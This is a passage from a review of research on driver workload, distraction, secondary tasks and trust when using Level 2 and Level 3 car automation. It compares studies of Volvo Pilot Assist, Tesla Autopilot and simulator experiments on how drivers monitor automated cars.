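| Straight motorway, first session | 431 ms | 476 ms | 45 ms |
| Straight motorway, after 6–8 weeks | 419 ms | 439 ms | 20 ms |
| Mountain motorway, first session | 435 ms | 483 ms | 48 ms |
| Mountain motorway, after 6–8 weeks | 434 ms | 479 ms | 45 ms |

Reactions were slower with the automation on in every case, and drivers missed slightly more of the vibrations. Strayer and colleagues conclude that automation did not reduce workload, and that drivers may have paid more attention to the road when the car was driving than when they drove themselves. The effect is statistically clear but small. A car at 75 mph travels about a metre and a half in 45 milliseconds, and the delay was in responding to a vibration, not in braking.

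There is some evidence that the drivers' slow reactions were not caused by disengagement. Their reactions got faster over time, whereas disengaged drivers would probably have become more disengaged, and slower, as the novelty wore off. The brain recordings are weaker evidence. The rhythm that strengthens when people stop attending to what they see was no stronger under automation, but the recordings did not show extra effort either, so they may not have been sensitive enough to detect either change. However, a researcher sat in the car throughout, and people might have supervised less carefully on their own.

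*Partially automated driving has higher workload than manual driving* also reports a small road study in which eight people tried three Level 2 cars and rated their workload higher with the automation on. More often, though, drivers' workload ratings disagree with their reactions. The Utah drivers, for example, said in surveys that the automation made driving less stressful.

Stapel and colleagues had sixteen people drive a Tesla Model S on Dutch motorways in 2017, with and without Autopilot. Half were Tesla owners and half had never used driving automation. The owners rated their workload lower with Autopilot on, while the newcomers rated it about the same either way. But drivers' reactions to a tone suggested that mental load was higher with Autopilot on, particularly in complex traffic. The researchers conclude that drivers underestimate how much work attentive monitoring takes.

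Experienced drivers stay in lane and keep their distance from the vehicle ahead almost automatically, so handing those tasks to the car saves them movement but not much thought. They now have to watch both the road and the car, guess what the car is about to do and decide whether to step in, which few people have practised. The questionnaire total can fall because it includes the reduced physical effort and perhaps the reduced frustration, whereas the detection task mainly measures the extra thinking.

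This explanation is incomplete, because ratings of mental demand alone sometimes fall too. In one simulator study that Vasta and Biondi cite, 20 people drove for only five minutes and rated partial automation as less mentally demanding. Their brain responses to unexpected sounds were also weaker under automation, which suggests that they had less attention to spare. Young and Stanton's theory predicts that demand and spare attention will both fall within minutes.

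The road studies fit that theory less well. If capacity shrinks to match an easy task, automation should slow reactions most on quiet, simple roads. But the Dutch drivers' reactions suffered most in complex traffic, and after several weeks of commuting, the Utah drivers showed a bigger gap on the mountain road than on the straight one. Both results are easier to explain if supervising is demanding, especially on difficult roads. Shrinking capacity may still matter on long, dull drives, which neither experiment included.

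### What the design causes and what drivers choose

Some of these effects come directly from the task. A Level 2 car reduces physical work and adds monitoring, whatever the driver's attitude. If Greenlee and colleagues are right, even a conscientious driver will miss more hazards as the drive goes on, because sustained attention declines involuntarily. Passive fatigue is also a direct effect, although drivers have some control over how long they drive before taking a break.

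Drivers have more choice about how they use the time that automation gives them. They can look further down the road, as the convoy drivers did, or turn to a phone, which is behavioural adaptation. Vasta and Biondi found an increase in other activities, which is also adaptation, even though average workload did not change.

In the Utah drivers' second session, after weeks of practice, the extra delay under automation on the straight motorway fell from 45 to 20 milliseconds. Strayer and colleagues conclude that drivers were paying less attention to the road, but the drivers might equally have become better at supervising and so needed less effort to do it as well as before. The detection task cannot distinguish between these explanations because it measures spare attention, not how well the driver is watching. The same drivers said they had grown more comfortable letting their minds wander,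 which favours the first explanation. If it is correct, they reduced their attention mainly on the motorway, since the delay barely changed on the mountain road.

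## Secondary tasks: what drivers do with the attention they free

A secondary task is anything a driver does that is not part of driving. Drivers ate, smoked, tuned the radio and talked to passengers long before cars could steer themselves, so a driver eating in a Level 2 car is not evidence that automation caused it. Researchers have to show that drivers do more of these tasks, or do them differently, when the car is steering and controlling its speed.

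*Understanding the Impact of Technology* (Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich, 2019) sorts secondary tasks by whether they occupy the driver's eyes, hands or mind. Looking at a pedestrian occupies the eyes, holding a phone occupies a hand, talking to a passenger occupies part of the mind, and texting occupies all three.

Secondary tasks are most dangerous when they take the driver's eyes off the road. A driver can hold a phone for ten minutes while watching the road, but may miss a car braking while reading a single message. Dunn and colleagues cite a 2006 analysis in which the risk of a crash or near-crash doubled when drivers looked away from the road ahead for more than two seconds in total. At 70 mph, a car covers about 63 metres in two seconds. The analysis also found that the longest glance away tended to be longer in more severe events.

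Counting secondary tasks can therefore mislead, because a driver who is chewing gum and listening to the radio is doing more of them than a driver who is reading an email. Watching the road doesn't fully protect drivers, since a later analysis of more than 3,500 American drivers also linked some purely mental tasks to crashes.

### Early evidence from a test track

In 2004 Rudin-Brown and Parker asked 18 experienced drivers to follow another car around a test track. Each person drove once controlling the gap themselves, at an average of two seconds, and twice with adaptive cruise control set to a gap of 1.4 or 2.4 seconds. While driving, they searched for items in a secondary task and responded to a signal that stood in for a hazard. With the cruise control on, they found more items per minute but responded to the hazard signal more slowly. The effect was larger in people who scored high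 on a thrill-seeking questionnaire.

Rudin-Brown and Parker decided when the cruise control was on and varied the order, so the drivers could not have saved the search task for an easy stretch. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the cruise control caused the change. But the researchers had asked the drivers to do the search task, and the drivers might have used their spare attention differently on their own. Only recordings of people driving without instructions can show what they would choose.

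### A month with Pilot Assist

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, has made such recordings with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The IIHS article *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes their first study, which followed 20 volunteers for a month. Ten drove a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control, and ten drove a Volvo S90 that also had Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system. Ian Reagan, who worked on the study, said that by the end of the month the Volvo drivers using Pilot Assist were over twice as likely to be disengaged as at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Study Underlines the Perils of Driver Disengagement* (2020).

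Ten drivers are too few to settle much. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) applied the same analysis to 29 people from the Boston area, who each had a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. Volvo's dealers updated the software twice during the trial without the researchers asking, so the team split the drivers into three groups. An earlier version of the paper, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), describes how the groups differed.

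| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Software | Original | Automated steering cut out less often | As B, with more insistent attention reminders |
| Recruited for | Commuting 5 days a week, 30 minutes of motorway each way | Same as A | At least 100 miles of motorway a week |
| Training stressed | The system's limits | The system's limits | The system's benefits |
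| Share of motorway time on tasks using eyes or hands | 13.4% | 11.8% | 22.6% |
| Share of motorway time spent holding a phone | 1.9% | 0.8% | 9.0% |

The last two rows cover all motorway driving above 25 mph, whether or not Pilot Assist was on. All three groups were more distracted with Pilot Assist than when driving manually. In groups A and B, distraction with Pilot Assist was greater in the second fortnight than in the first. Drivers in group C were highly distracted throughout, doing secondary tasks for more than 30% of the time they used Pilot Assist, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024).

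What group C did with that time matters for judging the danger. About three-quarters of its extra secondary activity, compared with either of the other groups, came from holding a phone. Its drivers spent only 0.5% of their motorway time tapping or swiping one, which was less than group A. Holding a phone occupies a hand but does not require the driver to look away, so 22.6% probably exaggerates how much less attention group C paid to the road. (The analysts coded what people were doing, and someone holding a phone may well glance at it.)

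Drivers rarely take both hands off the wheel, so even the 12-fold difference could amount to only a few seconds an hour. In the larger trial, every group had both hands off for less than 1% of its motorway driving.

### Owners and borrowers disagree

The comparison between owners and borrowers described earlier comes from the 2019 Virginia Tech study. Dunn and colleagues analysed recordings of 30 people driving their own cars over a year and 120 people who each borrowed a Level 2 car for four weeks. They noted what drivers were doing and where they were looking in short clips of ordinary driving, then compared clips with Level 2 on to clips in which it was available but off.

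| Measure | Owners, Level 2 on | Owners, Level 2 off | Borrowers, Level 2 on | Borrowers, Level 2 off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips with any secondary task | 58% | 47% | 60% | 69% |
| Time looking away from the road ahead | 20.3% | 13.0% | 16.8% | 18.1% |
| Time looking at things unrelated to driving | 10.7% | 4.4% | 5.7% | 7.8% |
| Glances away that lasted over 2 seconds | 4.4% | 0.2% | 3.4% | 3.3% |

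Owners did more secondary tasks and looked away for longer with the automation on. Their odds of doing something that used the eyes or hands were 1.8 times as high as with it off. Borrowers did fewer secondary tasks with the automation on.

Separating the tasks by type resolves some of the disagreement. Borrowers' drop in secondary tasks was clearest for mental tasks, such as talking to a passenger. For tasks that used the eyes or hands, the difference between Level 2 and manual driving was not statistically significant. But with the automation on, borrowers spent significantly less time looking at things unrelated to driving, so the two datasets still conflict on the most important measure.

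Dunn and colleagues think the borrowers did not yet trust the car because they were still in the novelty phase, testing the system. They also propose a later, experienced phase, in which drivers may become drowsy or inattentive from having too little to do. The explanation is plausible, but the owners and borrowers differed in more than experience. The borrowers had detailed training and were driving someone else's car. The researchers matched each owner's clips by time of day, day of the week and speed, but not the borrowers' clips. Some of the owners' systems only nudged the car back when it drifted towards a lane marking, which Dunn and colleagues acknowledge is not true Level 2 steering.

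Tesla owners, whose cars did steer continuously, were an exception. They did not take up noticeably more secondary tasks when the automation was on. But 9.3% of their glances at things unrelated to driving lasted more than two seconds, compared with 6.7% among the owners as a whole, a difference that counting tasks alone would have missed.

More recent evidence favours the owners' pattern. Klauer, Dunn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, combined four sets of naturalistic recordings: one of drivers new to Level 2, two of experienced users, and one of people whose cars had no automation. Drivers did secondary tasks more often, and for a larger share of the time, with Level 2 on than when it was available but off. Newcomers spent longer than experienced users on tasks involving the centre console or instrument panel, perhaps because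 they were still learning the controls.

### A higher level and growth over time

"Automation increases distraction" can mean that drivers are more distracted with the automation on than off, or that they become more distracted the longer they use it. Group C in the Volvo trial shows that the first can be true without the second.

The right countermeasures depend on whether distraction grows with use or is high from the first day. If it grows over weeks, a test drive will miss it, and training at the time of sale may wear off. If it is high from the first day, the car has to deal with inattention from the start. Growth is also better evidence of behavioural adaptation, because it is harder to attribute to the kind of person who signed up for the study.

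Reagan and colleagues did not expect group C's result. They suggest that its drivers adapted sooner because they spent so much time on the roads where Pilot Assist works best. If so, their distraction would have grown mostly in the first few days, too early for a comparison of one fortnight with the next to detect. The better steering, the more encouraging training or, with nine people, chance could equally explain the result. Reagan told IIHS that the researchers "couldn't say for sure" that the differences between groups came from the software.

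Measuring experience in hours of use avoids part of this problem. In *Exploring Driver Adaptation to Lower Levels of Automation (L2)*, Klauer, Han and colleagues reanalysed the recordings of borrowers that Dunn and colleagues had used. The recordings came from *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* (Russell, Blanco and colleagues, 2018). Klauer's team kept the 82 people who had used Level 2 for more than three hours and divided each person's use into the first three hours, the next five, and everything after that. They also separated tasks that earlier research had linked to crashes, such as texting, from safer ones, such as adjusting the radio.

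The risky tasks became more common from one phase to the next while Level 2 was on, and less common while it was available but off. The borrowers had seemed more careful with the automation when Dunn and colleagues averaged over the month and counted every kind of task, but they were turning to risky tasks within hours of use. This weakens the idea that a novelty phase protects drivers for several weeks, since a commuter who uses the system for an hour a day would pass the eight-hour mark in the second week.

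*Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* (Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues, 2023) covers the weeks of commuting between the two Utah test sessions described in the section on workload. Drivers' texting and other phone use also rose over those weeks, but it rose about as much in manual driving, so automation does not explain the increase. The drivers may have become comfortable in an unfamiliar car or stopped thinking about the camera. Texting was unusually rare in the first week and fairly steady afterwards, which fits drivers being more careful than usual at first.

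Anyone who had recorded only the driving with automation on would have seen the same rise and might have blamed the automation. This objection applies less to the growth in the Volvo trial, because Reagan and colleagues also tracked the same people's manual driving. It also applies less to the growth among Klauer and colleagues' borrowers, whose risky tasks became rarer when Level 2 was off.

### Does the automation cause the distraction?

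Drivers decide when to switch on Level 2 automation. A driver who wants to answer a message may switch it on first, because that seems safer than texting while steering. Researchers call this strategic activation. Another driver may use both the automation and the phone on a quiet road and neither in heavy traffic. In both cases, a camera would record more phone use with the automation on, even if the driver would have sent the same messages without it.

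Both explanations are realistic. Drivers already adjust when they do secondary tasks more than how they drive during them. Schneidereit (2017) examined 403 episodes of texting, smoking, eating and adjusting the radio or heating in everyday driving. Drivers slowed slightly for texting, especially at high speed, but not significantly for the other tasks. This suggests that their more important decisions may come earlier, when they decide when to start a task. Switching on the automation could be part of that decision.

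Drivers also choose which roads and conditions to use automation in. Perez, Terranova and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet*, studied 47 cars and found that drivers used Level 2 mostly on motorways. On trips where they used it, it was on about 32% of the time. The Utah commuters used it less in worse conditions, such as slow traffic, bad weather or roadworks.

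To avoid comparing motorways with town streets, the Virginia Tech researchers use only manual driving in which Level 2 was available but off. This excludes roads where the system cannot work, but it doesn't account for the driver's reasons for leaving the system off, which might include a lorry swerving ahead or an upcoming merge. Matching clips by driver, time and speed, as Dunn and colleagues did for the owners, makes the driving conditions more comparable. But two clips from the same motorway at 65 mph can still differ in how much the driver wanted to look at a phone, which Dunn and colleagues list as a limitation of their study.

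Cooper and colleagues took away the commuters' choice on one randomly selected day each week by telling them not to use the automation. They compared that day with another day in the same week that had similar weather, when the driver was free to use it or not. The people coding the videos covered the part of the screen that showed whether the automation was on, so that it could not influence their coding.

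On the free days, drivers texted more and did more secondary tasks overall with the automation on than when they had chosen to drive manually, which matches most other studies. But when Cooper and colleagues compared driving with the automation on to driving on the days without it, the differences in texting and total secondary tasks were not statistically significant. Listening to the radio was the only task that was clearly more common with the automation.

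An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a commuter texts for 10% of the time on easy stretches, which make up 70% of the journey, and 2% of the time on difficult ones. Automation has no effect on this driver's texting, but the driver uses it on all the easy stretches and none of the difficult ones. On a day when the driver is free to use automation, a researcher will record texting for 10% of the time with it on and 2% with it off, and may conclude that automation makes texting five times as common. On a day without automation, the same driver texts for 7.6% of the journey, and comparing the 10% with this figure removes most of the apparent effect. In the real data, the figures for texting and total secondary tasks on days without automation were also between those for automation on and automation off.

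This is the best evidence that road conditions and drivers' choices explain much of the difference found elsewhere. It does not rule out an effect of automation, because a study of 30 people could have missed a moderate one. The drivers also knew that a camera was recording them and had agreed to carry no passengers. Cooper and colleagues recorded tasks but not glances, so a driver could have sent the same number of texts on both kinds of day but looked at the phone longer each time when the car was steering.

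Automated steering removes the need to look up every few seconds. Dunn and colleagues found that when owners were doing something with their eyes or hands, 7% of their glances away from the road lasted more than two seconds with Level 2 on, compared with 0.4% when it was available but off. Strategic activation could explain part of this difference if owners saved their most absorbing tasks for the automation, but the preference would have to be very strong to explain all of it. Drivers in the 2004 experiment had no such choice, and they also did more of the secondary task and reacted more slowly with automation. Automation most likely lengthens glances and lets drivers get further with a task once they have started, but its effect on how often they start one in everyday driving is still uncertain.

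The Volvo trial is a little more informative. According to IIHS, drivers were more distracted with Pilot Assist whether they used it a lot or hardly at all. Drivers who rarely use it might switch it on specifically to pick up a phone. That explanation is less convincing for drivers who have it on for most of a journey, since they are less selective about when they use it, though they may still turn it off when the traffic gets difficult.

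Strategic activation could also explain the borrowers' pattern, in which risky tasks increased with Level 2 on and decreased with it off. Drivers who learn to wait until the automation is on to send messages would produce both trends without sending any more messages. To rule this out, researchers would need to check whether each driver's total number of secondary tasks over whole journeys rose.

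Whether this matters for safety depends on that total. Dunn and colleagues point out that people who are going to look at a phone anyway may do it more safely while the car is keeping its lane and distance. That argument is reasonable if drivers only move their texting from manual stretches to automated ones, at least until the system encounters something it cannot handle. It fails if the automation leads them to text more or to look away for longer at a time. The crash and near-crash data for owners and borrowers are inconclusive. Owners were more distracted with assistance on, but had similar rates with it on and off. Borrowers were not more distracted with it on, but had about twice as many events per thousand minutes, though this was based on only 54 events and counted driving with just one of the two systems active.

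A larger study is meant to examine directly whether drivers switch on Level 2 when they are planning to do something distracting or are becoming drowsy. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) describes a plan to examine, with Virginia Tech, recordings of more than 230 drivers, each observed for up to 18 months. The foundation notes that most earlier research used the first versions of these systems, before carmakers improved their driver monitoring. As of July 2026, its project page gave the plan but no results.

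The order of events in such recordings could suggest why drivers pick up the phone. If they often do so a few seconds after switching on the automation, they probably switched it on for that purpose. If they pick it up twenty minutes later, boredom or growing confidence is more likely. The recordings would still not show whether a driver who switched on the automation to read a message would otherwise have read it while steering or waited until the end of the journey. Another study that withheld automation on randomly chosen days, this time measuring glances and using far more drivers, would come closer to answering that.

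### When a secondary task is permitted or useful

At Level 3, the driver may watch a film but has to respond to a take-over request, so the most important feature of a secondary task is how easily the driver can drop it and work out what is happening. A driver listening to a podcast can glance up from time to time and has nothing to put down, while someone typing on a laptop has to stop, move it and find the wheel. Cooper and colleagues cite studies in which complex secondary tasks slowed drivers' return to control.

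Secondary tasks can also keep people awake. Cooper and colleagues mention simulator research in which a secondary task seemed to protect drivers from the fatigue caused by having too little to do, and some researchers have suggested using tasks deliberately for this. But simulator participants can usually do only what the researchers allow, while drivers on a real commute can open a window, change the music or start a conversation. The Utah drivers looked no more tired with the automation on than on the days without it. Radio listening was the only activity that clearly increased, so some of them may have been using it to stay alert.

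This suggests that music or a podcast is a reasonable choice at Level 2, where the driver must keep watching, because both leave the eyes on the road and the hands free. Cooper and colleagues do not consider radio listening a significant safety concern. A phone game might keep a sleepy driver awake just as well, but it would take the driver's eyes off the road.

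## Trust: when confidence in the system reduces checking

Researchers use the word "trust" for a driver's belief that the car can cope alone, and many treat it as the main reason people stop checking automated systems. A driver who looks at a phone for longer when the car is steering may have come to trust the car, or may simply have a message to answer.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when a person is uncertain and has something to lose. Reliance means leaving a job to the system. The two usually go together, but someone who trusts adaptive cruise control may leave it off because they enjoy driving, and an exhausted driver may switch on automated steering without trusting it much.

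A driver who expects adaptive cruise control to stop at a red light is overreliant, because the system cannot do that. Complacency means checking too rarely on a task that the system usually does well. If a car steers correctly through 9,999 bends out of 10,000, letting it steer is reasonable, but the driver may still be checking too rarely to catch the one mistake. Calling this driver complacent requires some idea of how much checking would be enough.

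The usual argument that trust is dangerous has three premises:

1. When a system performs reliably, people come to trust it.
2. People who trust a system check it less.
3. People who check less miss critical information.

If all of these are true, a more reliable car will have a driver who is worse at catching its remaining mistakes.

### Does reliable performance raise trust?

Confidence in the system usually reduces checking over the first few drives, at least in simulators. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 45 people drive the same simulated city commute five times over about two weeks. The car had a Level 2 system that could handle traffic lights and pedestrians. For 22 people, the system worked faultlessly until near the end of the last drive. For the other 23, it also reached its limits five times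 in each drive, and gave four seconds' warning before handing back control.

Trust was higher before the fourth and fifth drives than before the first. It was also higher overall among people whose car never reached a limit, at 3.54 out of 5 compared with 3.21 for the others. However, these people had already reported more trust before their first drive. The researchers also tested the two groups months apart and did not assign people to them at random, so the limits may explain only part of the difference.

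Results from real roads are less consistent. The Department for Transport cites several Level 2 studies in which trust grew with experience, but also reports that trust did not change with familiarity in Stapel, Gentner and Happee's *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation* (2022). The experienced drivers in that study had probably already decided how much they trusted the system, and the newcomers used it for only about an hour. Drivers may also have less reason to grow more trusting of real cars, which can brake late or drift towards a lane marking, whereas researchers can program a simulated car to drive perfectly.

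Trust in a system can also rise for one part of its job and fall for another. In a 2018 study by Walker and colleagues, described by the department, after a real drive in a Level 2 car people were less confident that it could cope with rain, darkness or a deer in the road, even though they had not met all of these on the drive. Presumably they had learned enough about the car's general abilities to guess at its limits.

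Trust falls after a failure but can recover within minutes. In Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek's *How Can I Trust You?* (2025), 40 people used a Level 3 system in a motorway simulator. On one drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Trust fell by roughly a third on average. Among people who experienced the failures early in the drive, it recovered fully within about ten minutes, before the drive ended.

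Between 2019 and 2025, U.S. drivers' trust in Level 2 to prevent crashes rose, while their trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* bases these findings on national surveys of about 2,000 people a year. Drivers also became less worried about every Level 2 risk in the survey, including overreliance, though 44% were still very or extremely concerned about overreliance in 2025. These trends are weak evidence that reliable performance builds trust, because the survey was not limited to people who had used the systems. Respondents watched a video explaining the levels, and news coverage may have influenced their answers. The foundation suggests that reports of robotaxi incidents may explain the growing doubts about full automation.

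### Does trust reduce checking?

Ebinger and colleagues also compared an easy drive in sunshine with one in heavy rain, during which the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times. The researchers told participants that half their pay depended on how well the rainy drive went. Participants could watch YouTube on a tablet throughout.

| | Easy drive | Risky drive |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust, out of 7 | 5.7 | 3.8 |
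| Share of time looking at the video | 42% | 27% |
| Times the driver took control | 1.3 | 3.3 |

Trust and checking changed together, as predicted. But the rain, the swerves and the money could each have made people look up without any change in trust. For example, a driver might watch the road more in heavy rain because it is harder to see. The experiment therefore shows that drivers respond sensibly to risk, but not that trust controls where they look.

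Studies disagree on whether people's stated trust in a system is related to how closely they monitor it. Ebinger and colleagues list several that found a link and others that found none. Papadimitriou, Schneider and colleagues (2020) report a similar split across different kinds of transport in *Transport safety and human factors in the era of automation*. In flight simulators, pilots with more trust monitored less. In a driving study, however, trust did not predict how often people looked at places where a hazard might emerge. Among trainee ship's officers, trust was unrelated to how quickly they noticed that the autopilot had failed, and the most trusting trainee noticed first.

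In a small test-track study, people looked up at the road least often during the task in which the fewest of them said they trusted the system. Morales-Alvarez, Smirnov and colleagues (2020), in *Vehicle Automation Field Test*, asked 13 people to let a car steer itself while they did nothing else, read tongue twisters aloud from a phone, or typed them. Eleven said they trusted the system when they had no other task, six when reading and three when typing.

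Morales-Alvarez and colleagues interpret the drivers' long looks at the phone as a sign of trust, but the drivers' answers contradicted this interpretation. A simpler explanation is that the researchers had told them to type a tongue twister, which is hard. The drivers may have understood that this was a bad time to depend on the car.

Some researchers want to measure trust through behaviour. *Trust in Automated Vehicles*, a 2024 editorial, recommends combining questionnaires, which miss short-term changes, with measures that can follow trust from moment to moment, and mentions a proposal to use secondary tasks for this purpose. But if researchers count looking at a phone as trust, they cannot use it as evidence that trust makes people look at phones. To test that claim, they need to measure trust as an attitude, separately from the behaviour.

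Trust is therefore one of several influences on checking. A driver's answers on a trust questionnaire help predict their behaviour, but so do the difficulty of the road and whatever else the driver is doing.

### Does less checking lead to missed failures?

The classic evidence comes from aviation research. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave people a simplified flying task on a computer. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The system sometimes missed a fault, which the participant then had to catch. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between higher and lower for others.

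People using automation with constant reliability caught about a third of its failures, compared with about 80% for those using automation whose reliability varied. The difference appeared after roughly 20 minutes. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very well in both conditions, so they could do the job but missed failures when other tasks competed for their attention. Monitoring alongside other tasks resembles driving while using a phone more than driving while only watching the road.

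The experiment linked steady reliability to missed failures. It did not record where people looked, so reduced checking was inferred from the failures they missed.

Nkusi and colleagues tracked drivers' eyes and ended the last drive with a system failure that gave no warning. The car did not respond to a construction barrier or to the 10 km/h sign 50 metres before it, and the display still showed the system as active. An attentive driver at 30 km/h had nearly six seconds to respond after reaching the sign.

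| | Car had never reached a limit | Car had reached its limits often |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 22 | 23 |
| Acted only after passing the sign | 19 | 15 |
| Of those, came within 1.5 seconds of a collision | 8 | 4 |
| Hit the obstacle | 2 | 1 |

Drivers who had never experienced a system limit reacted significantly later than those who had. Both groups had spent about 20% of their time looking away from the road, so total time looking away cannot explain the difference. A driver monitoring system warned drivers who looked away for too long, which probably kept the figures similar. The group that had not experienced limits seemed to make more long glances, but the researchers did not test this statistically. Drivers who had experienced limits looked at the instrument display more, perhaps to see whether the system was about to reach one.

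Looking at a hazard may not be enough to avoid it. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had 106 Volvo employees supervise a car that followed another vehicle around a test track. After 30 minutes of almost faultless driving, the vehicle in front swerved to reveal a stationary dummy car or a bag of rubbish about three seconds ahead. In the two experiments where the car would not brake for the object, 21 of 76 drivers hit it while looking at it.

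Reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and, in some conditions, their hands on the wheel. All the drivers knew they were supposed to supervise, and some had attended a class on the car's limits about a week earlier. Victor and colleagues conclude that the drivers did not understand that they needed to act. They had seen the object but expected the car to deal with it.

Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, found that requiring hands on the wheel did not make such drivers respond earlier, and that only drivers who reported high trust in the car crashed. Drivers rated their trust after the event, which may have influenced their ratings. Drivers on a test track may also assume that the organisers will keep them safe, and a safety driver was in the car.

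Even so, the result shows that the usual argument is incomplete, because trust can cause a crash even when the driver is watching the road. A driver who sees a stopped car has to decide whether the automation has detected it too, and one who trusts the automation may wait too long for it to respond. Checking the automation therefore means judging whether it will handle the situation, as well as watching the road.

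### When it is reasonable to check less

Moray and Inagaki (2000) object in *Attention and complacency* that researchers often diagnose complacency from missed failures alone. Someone watching several things will sometimes be looking elsewhere when one of them fails, even if they divide their attention as well as possible. To show complacency, researchers would have to work out how often the person should have looked and show that they looked less often.

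This is a strong objection to the 1993 experiment. Its participants had two other tasks, and the automation was right much of the time, so catching only a third of the failures could have been sensible if the other tasks mattered more.

An invented example shows what the calculation involves. Suppose a driver on a quiet motorway is choosing music and could look up every ten seconds. Looking is worthwhile if

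chance of a failure × chance that looking prevents the crash × harm from the crash > cost of looking.

Suppose an automated car makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours, which is once in 360,000 ten-second intervals. Looking up prevents the resulting crash nine times out of ten, and the crash would do £200,000 of harm. Each look is then worth 50p on average. If the interruption costs the driver the equivalent of 5p, the driver should look. If the car improves until it makes such a mistake only once in 100,000 hours, each look is worth half a penny, and it becomes reasonable to skip some.

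Whether a look is worthwhile also depends on whose harm counts. If only £10,000 of the cost would fall on the driver, a look in the less reliable car is worth 2.5p to them. A selfish driver would then keep choosing music, even though other road users would want them to look up. Checking less can therefore be rational for the driver but too little for public safety.

Drivers also have no good way of learning the failure rate. Suppose a driver uses the automation for an hour on each of 230 working days. The less reliable car has a 79% chance of getting through the year without a dangerous mistake, and the car that is a hundred times better has a 99.8% chance. A faultless year is therefore likely in either car, and is only weak evidence of which one the driver has. A driver who began the year thinking the two equally likely should, after a faultless year, be only about 56% sure of having the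 better one.

The driver, though, may feel that 230 faultless hours are overwhelming evidence that the system is reliable. Throughout those hours, looking up took a little effort and made no difference. A driver who looks away also misses small errors that might have warned them, such as the car braking late for a merging lorry.

Checking at a fixed rate would be wasteful, because failures are more likely in some places than others. A sensible driver would check more often near roadworks than on an empty, straight road, and there is evidence that drivers do something like this. In Morales-Alvarez and colleagues' study, drivers looked up more often as they approached a curve, whichever phone task they were doing.

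The best-known evidence from ordinary driving is a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of Tesla owners. In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, Fridman and colleagues (2019) examined almost 19,000 times that drivers took control back from Autopilot, and identified those that were responses to difficult situations. The owners used Autopilot for about a third of their miles, yet stayed watchful enough to step in when the driving became difficult. Another naturalistic study that the Department for Transport cites found that Tesla drivers had their eyes on the road 89% of the time when Autopilot was on.

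These findings are reassuring about the system of that period, but analysing take-overs reveals little about hazards that drivers never noticed and escaped by luck. The participants were also a small group of early owners who knew that cameras were recording them. Autopilot was less capable then, and its frequent mistakes may have kept them alert. If so, the result does not carry over to a car that almost never makes mistakes.

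Selective checking also works only if the driver knows what is difficult for the car. Drivers can usually see a bend coming, but not a stationary car hidden behind the vehicle in front. Some of the system's weaknesses are also hard to guess. The department describes a survey of more than 700 people in China in which only 9% knew that Autopilot could not accurately detect pedestrians at night. A driver who relaxes on a quiet, dark road may be checking less just when the system is more likely to miss a pedestrian.

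### When better information means less looking

Better information could help drivers decide when to look, but it can also lead them to look less. In *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance*, Petersen, Robert and colleagues (2019) tested this with 30 people in a simulator. The car drove itself along a 70 mph road but could not steer around stopped vehicles. While it drove, the drivers searched a touchscreen for a letter Q among Os. They earned points for each Q they found and lost points for getting too close to a stopped vehicle.

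Each person drove under three conditions. In one, the car gave no spoken messages. In the second, it announced "Stopped vehicle ahead". In the third, it followed this with either "No action needed" or "Take control now".

| | No message | Announcement | Announcement and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated situation awareness | 7.9 | 8.2 | 8.9 |
| Trust score | 27.8 | 30.6 | 31.3 |
| Share of time looking at the road | 18% | 12% | 12.5% |
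| Time before taking control | 9.1 s | 8.0 s | 9.9 s |
| Distance from the stopped vehicle when changing lane | 97 m | 130 m | 85 m |

With the advice, drivers felt they understood the situation better, trusted the car more and looked at the road less. Those with more trust also got more of the letter task done, whereas trust made little difference to their scores in the other two conditions. (The messages did not significantly raise the average score by themselves.)

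Trust and awareness rose together in these results, which complicates the idea that trust grows at the expense of awareness. The drivers could watch the road less because the car gave them the information they needed. Petersen and colleagues regard this as a success, and it could be one at Level 3, where drivers are allowed to look away.

At Level 2 the same result is worrying. The drivers rated their own awareness, and the messages covered only stopped vehicles. The simulated road had no other moving traffic, so the drivers had nothing else to miss. On a real road, a driver might know about the broken-down car ahead but miss the motorcycle alongside. The messages were also always correct, so the experiment cannot show what would happen if one failed to come.

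In this experiment too, stated trust did not predict behaviour. Drivers reported about the same trust with the advice as with the simple announcement, but with the advice they waited nearly two seconds longer to take control and got 45 metres closer to the stopped vehicle. They may have been waiting for the car to tell them what to do.

### Matching trust to what the car can do

Researchers use the term "calibration" for how well trust matches a system's real ability. Better calibration can require more trust as well as less. The Department for Transport describes a road study in which drivers who trusted Level 2 systems less also used them less. Sceptical drivers may therefore never learn from experience what the systems do well.

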